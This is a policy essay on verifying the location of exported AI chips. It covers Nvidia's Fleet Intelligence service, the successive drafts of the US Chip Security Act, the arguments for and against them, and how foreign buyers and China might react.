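In December 2025 Nvidia announced an optional monitoring service that customers install themselves. Evertiq's *Nvidia pilots chip-tracking software amid rising smuggling concerns* (2025) cites a Reuters report that the software could work out which country a chip was in from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers, starting with the Blackwell generation. The service, called Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026).

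Its main purpose is maintenance. A small program on each server sends Nvidia data on power use, temperature and faults, but can't change the server's settings. It also collects signed measurements from the chips, which Nvidia checks daily or on request to confirm that each chip is genuine and its firmware is unaltered. Nvidia supports monitoring on its Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but offers the signed checks only on the last two, which excludes Hopper chips such as the H100 and H200. The H100 demonstration suggests that the older chips could support these checks too, so the limit may be in the product rather than the hardware.

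The service was voluntary at first. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* described a report that cloud companies in Southeast Asia would have to join the monitoring to qualify as official Nvidia partners. Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that Nvidia said on 30 November it would require all "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. The tool will verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026).

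By then the service covered more than 100,000 chips, as EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reported. That is good evidence that location checks can run on ordinary commercial hardware. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the Chip Security Act, also says Nvidia staff told him privately "yeah, of course we can do this". According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), the staff never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to a request to confirm it.

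It is less clear how well the tool would work against a customer who cheats. Nvidia's description gives no error rate for locations and doesn't explain how the service would treat a chip that stops reporting. The new requirement covers the cloud companies that can serve as fronts for large orders, but not shell companies that buy from resellers and never run a cloud service. 凤凰网's *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that Nvidia gave no start date and didn't say whether customers must install the tool on equipment they already own.

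### Usage limits and off-switches

Location checks only report a problem, while some other hardware-enabled mechanisms would act on it. Brass and Aarne discuss "region locking", in which a chip slows down or stops working if it can't confirm that it is somewhere permitted. Other proposals would measure how much computing an owner does, or tie chips together in fixed sets, as rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* suggests. The most ambitious proposal, described in Aarne and Petrie's *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (2025), is a separate processor beside the AI chip that could prove what the chip has done and restrict what it does next. CNAS (2024) gives the iPhone as a simpler example already in use, because its hardware blocks unauthorised apps, but iPhone owners rarely stand to gain millions of dollars by defeating the lock. A secure off-switch for AI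 chips might need changes to the chip itself, and major redesigns usually take two to three years. It would also need a reliable clock on the chip, to measure the time since the last successful check, and far fewer false alarms than location checks seem likely to produce at first. A false alarm that only prompts an inspection does little harm, but one that switched off a data centre could cost an honest customer a great deal of money. The IAPS plan would therefore allow automatic penalties only after the location checks had been thoroughly tested.

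## The Chip Security Act and the objections to it

Delaney doesn't appear to have taken a public position on the Chip Security Act, the US bill that would require location checks on exported AI chips. The bill is only loosely related to what he has proposed. The rules he and Covino suggested for American models overseas were about securing the models, which the bill doesn't cover. His deterrence memo supports research on verification, and the bill could help with that because it would let the government keep a record of where exported chips are. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that such records could later help verify a treaty on AI.

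### What the bill would require

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the bill on 9 May 2025, according to AI Frontiers. Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan introduced a House version on 15 May. The official record, the U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025), lists seven other House sponsors, for a total of four Republicans and four Democrats.

The bill defines the chips it covers by their export classification, the code BIS uses to decide which goods need a licence. It names four codes, which together cover the most advanced AI chips and the servers that contain them, and it also applies to any similar code that replaces them.

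The May 2025 version of the bill, reproduced in AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), would give the Commerce Secretary 180 days to require that every covered chip have a location-checking mechanism before it is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical security measure, but it would have to be feasible on the day the bill became law.

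By the same deadline, anyone with an export licence or other authorisation would have to start telling BIS when they learn from credible information that a chip is in the wrong place, that it has gone to the wrong user, or that someone has tried to tamper with it. A seller whose sale needed no licence might have no duty to report.

Commerce would also have a year to study further mechanisms, including ways to prevent tampering, ways to check what work a chip is doing, and "methods to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. For each one, officials would estimate the cost, the effect on the chip's performance, the risk of new vulnerabilities, and what an attacker would have to spend to defeat it at scale. Any mechanism the Secretary thought appropriate would become compulsory within two more years.

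The bill would allow the Secretary to record the location and user of every exported chip, and to require licence holders to supply this information. This is close to the registry that Grunewald and Fist wanted, except that the Secretary would not have to create it. The location requirement would do little about the hundreds of thousands of chips that smugglers have probably already moved to China.

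### How the drafts changed

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a July rewrite of the bill, extended the first deadline to a year and listed what would count as a mechanism. The list includes a timed message from a landmark server, periodic audits at the customer's site, and certification by an American company that it still has secure and continuous control of its chips. The May text had required the chip to be "outfitted" with a mechanism, but the July draft would require the mechanism to "secure" the chip, so the chip itself might not need to change.

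This was a large concession, because Commerce could satisfy the July draft with inspections much like those Nvidia and Super Micro were already carrying out.

The draft also seems to drop from the study both checks on a chip's workload and ways of changing what an illegally acquired chip can do. It exempts companies that only manufacture chips to someone else's design, and lets Commerce leave out chips that aren't marketed for AI data centres. If competition from foreign chips undermined the law, Commerce could extend American export controls to chips made abroad with American technology. If that failed, Commerce could waive any requirement of the Act on seven days' notice to Congress.

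Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. The main differences are these:

| | May 2025 | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first mechanisms | 180 days | 1 year | 1 year |
| What they must do | Verify location | Verify location | Show whether a chip has gone to a "destination of concern", as far as practicable |
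| What companies must report | Credible information about diversion or tampering | The same | Any failure to confirm that a chip hasn't been diverted, including evidence of tampering |
| Deadline for the study | 1 year | 2 years | 2 years |
| Further mechanisms the Secretary finds appropriate | Compulsory | Compulsory | Optional |

Rehman mainly objects to how much time the bill allows. If it becomes law in December 2026, the first mechanisms would be due by December 2027, and improved ones might not arrive until December 2030. The later drafts add six months to the first deadline, and at Epoch AI's estimated rate for 2025, smugglers would move about 140,000 chips in that time. Commerce could act sooner, since these are maximum periods.

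The March text is stronger than the original in one respect. It would require a company to tell BIS whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was still somewhere permitted, after a reasonable time for checks or repairs. Officials would therefore learn about chips that had stopped responding, whereas the May version would have required companies to report only what they knew. The March text's narrower purpose also suits timing checks, which are best at showing that a chip is not in China.

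An amendment offered to the annual defence bill in June 2026 begins with an assessment. If the requirement had to wait for the results, smugglers would gain still more time, but Commerce could look for weaknesses before imposing it.

### From committee to the defence bill

The Foreign Affairs Committee took up the bill on 26 March 2026. Some accounts wrongly describe its vote as approval by Congress. Supporters then tried to attach the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

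In November, lawmakers and advocates thought chip legislation had become more likely to pass after news that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had a relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence agent (The Straits Times, *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China's access*, 2026). Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he hadn't believed she was an agent and had never given her sensitive information (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He also conceded that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", though he had said in 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion.

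Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Scott, the committee's chairman, signalled his support for the chip bills for the first time that day. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), the package needed only his approval, because House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the bills. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. If the bills pass together, location checks would help enforce a ban written into law, which the administration couldn't drop as easily as a licensing policy.

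As of 4 December the final text wasn't public and the Chip Security Act wasn't law. It could still be changed or dropped. In 2025 Nvidia lobbied, with White House support, to remove another chip measure from that year's defence bill, and Congress left it out. The former Republican congressman Todd Tiahrt wants the same outcome this year. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026), he calls for a defence bill that doesn't harm the AI chip industry.

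### Backdoors, kill switches and the Clipper chip

Nvidia has campaigned under the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A backdoor is a hidden way into a system, and a kill switch would let someone turn a chip off remotely. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit whose Action Fund supports the bill, responds in its piece *The Chip Security Act* that the bill explicitly forbids all three.

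That goes too far. The clause it relies on, which appears in the July draft, only prevents the Act from being read as directing Commerce to require such features. Commerce might still try to impose a kill switch under other powers. The May text had no such clause. It ordered a study of ways to change how illegally acquired chips work, and would have made those methods compulsory if the Secretary approved. Nvidia's complaint therefore had some basis in the original bill but has much less in the July draft. The final text should be judged partly on whether it keeps the clause.

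Opponents also have reason to expect further demands. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, plans to introduce a stricter bill in the new year, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). His bill would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, and the licence would have to be verified before the chip could connect. This is fairly close to what Nvidia fears, but Congress can reject Foster's bill and still pass the Chip Security Act.

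The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, an American policy group, has cited the Clipper chip as a precedent. The Clinton administration proposed the chip in 1993. The National Security Agency designed it to encrypt phone calls, with the government holding copies of the keys so that investigators with legal authority could listen in. In 1994 the computer scientist Matt Blaze showed that users could use the chip's encryption without giving the government access. The project failed within a few years.

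The comparison to the Clipper chip is weak on privacy, because the Clipper chip gave the government a way to read people's messages, whereas a timing check reveals only roughly where a chip is. The registry is a bigger concern, since it would put the location and user of every exported chip in one place, which might attract hackers.

The comparison works better as a warning about engineering. Clipper's flaw was in the feature meant to give the government oversight, and an outsider found it after the government had adopted the design. Software that answers outside messages also gives attackers a new target. Both 2025 texts required Commerce to study new vulnerabilities, but only for the later mechanisms, and the location checks could take effect before that study was finished. This objection does apply to the text, though an independent test of the location software before the deadline would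 largely address it.

### Whether companies could comply

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", Newsroom America reports. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, replies that chipmakers could choose any feasible mechanism. Its paper *The Chip Security Act* stresses that the bill prescribes no particular method.

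The supporters are right about feasibility. The bill has always required only techniques that are feasible when it becomes law, and since July 2025 an audit could be enough to satisfy it. Nvidia has also weakened its trade association's case by deciding to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for many overseas cloud companies. Huang presented it to the Senate as a tool to "detect and prevent chip smuggling".

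Location verification software is better described as untested, since there is little public evidence of how well it works when customers cheat. ASF and GeoComply's *The Chip Security Act* (2026) urges Congress to pass the bill and describes location verification as existing technology. GeoComply sells location technology, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

### False assurance and the burden on honest companies

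Accepting more methods makes the law easier to comply with, but a passed check then proves less. Critics in Tech Policy Press have warned of false assurance, and the later drafts make this concern more serious. An official might treat a timed reply and a company's annual stocktake as equally good evidence when they are not.

Inspections are the clearest case. Rehman points out that the March text calls only for "periodic" ones, so a customer might know when to expect them and move anything incriminating. Nuclear inspectors make random or short-notice visits for this reason. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors say, the defendants had time to fill a warehouse with replica servers. Huang told the Senate that when Nvidia inspected Megaspeed's data centres, Megaspeed "did not want us to look at some of the boxes".

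Certification looks safer under the July draft because only companies headquartered in the United States, or their subsidiaries, could certify their own chips. A front company in Southeast Asia couldn't do so unless an American firm owned it.

The same option would address much of the complaint about compliance costs, which Tech Policy Press also raised. Large American cloud companies could certify chips that they already count and guard. Chip designers and foreign operators would do most of the extra work, which is reasonable given how smugglers obtain chips. For those operators, software would probably be much cheaper than repeated visits by auditors.

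How well the bill worked would depend heavily on Commerce. The Secretary would decide which mechanisms count and whether to keep a registry, and under the July draft could eventually waive the whole law. According to the Center for AI Safety, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios has confirmed that the administration is exploring location verification. But former officials have accused Commerce's leaders of blocking smuggling investigations, and a department that didn't want to find smuggled chips could comply with the bill without finding many. Rehman would make the registry compulsory, which seems the most useful single change because timing checks depend on such a record.

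The bill also has at least one clear drafting mistake. The July version gives Commerce two years to finish its study but requires a report to Congress on the results after one year.

### China's reaction and foreign buyers

At the end of July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors. The bill had not yet reached a committee vote, so the debate alone had given China a reason to distrust American chips, or an excuse to discourage companies from buying them. An excuse seems at least as likely, since China was restricting H20 imports and promoting its own chips at the time.

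Chinese distrust would cost Nvidia less now than it would have then. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China and has stopped selling the H200 under licence, although it still made $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips, Faisal reports.

Buyers in countries such as Malaysia matter more. They might resent a requirement that lets a foreign government check on their equipment, and China would like to sell them its own chips instead. So far China's chip industry has been too small to supply many of them, which has protected American sellers, but that may change.

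The Foundation for American Innovation expects the bill to help sales, because a government that knows where its chips are can allow more exports. The bill's text gives this some support. The May version would require annual reports recommending where Commerce could relax controls for chips with approved mechanisms, and the July draft suggests faster licences for chips with better mechanisms. Neither version requires Commerce to relax controls or speed up licences. A Malaysian data centre would therefore have to accept the checks, but would get easier access to chips only if Commerce later decided to grant it.
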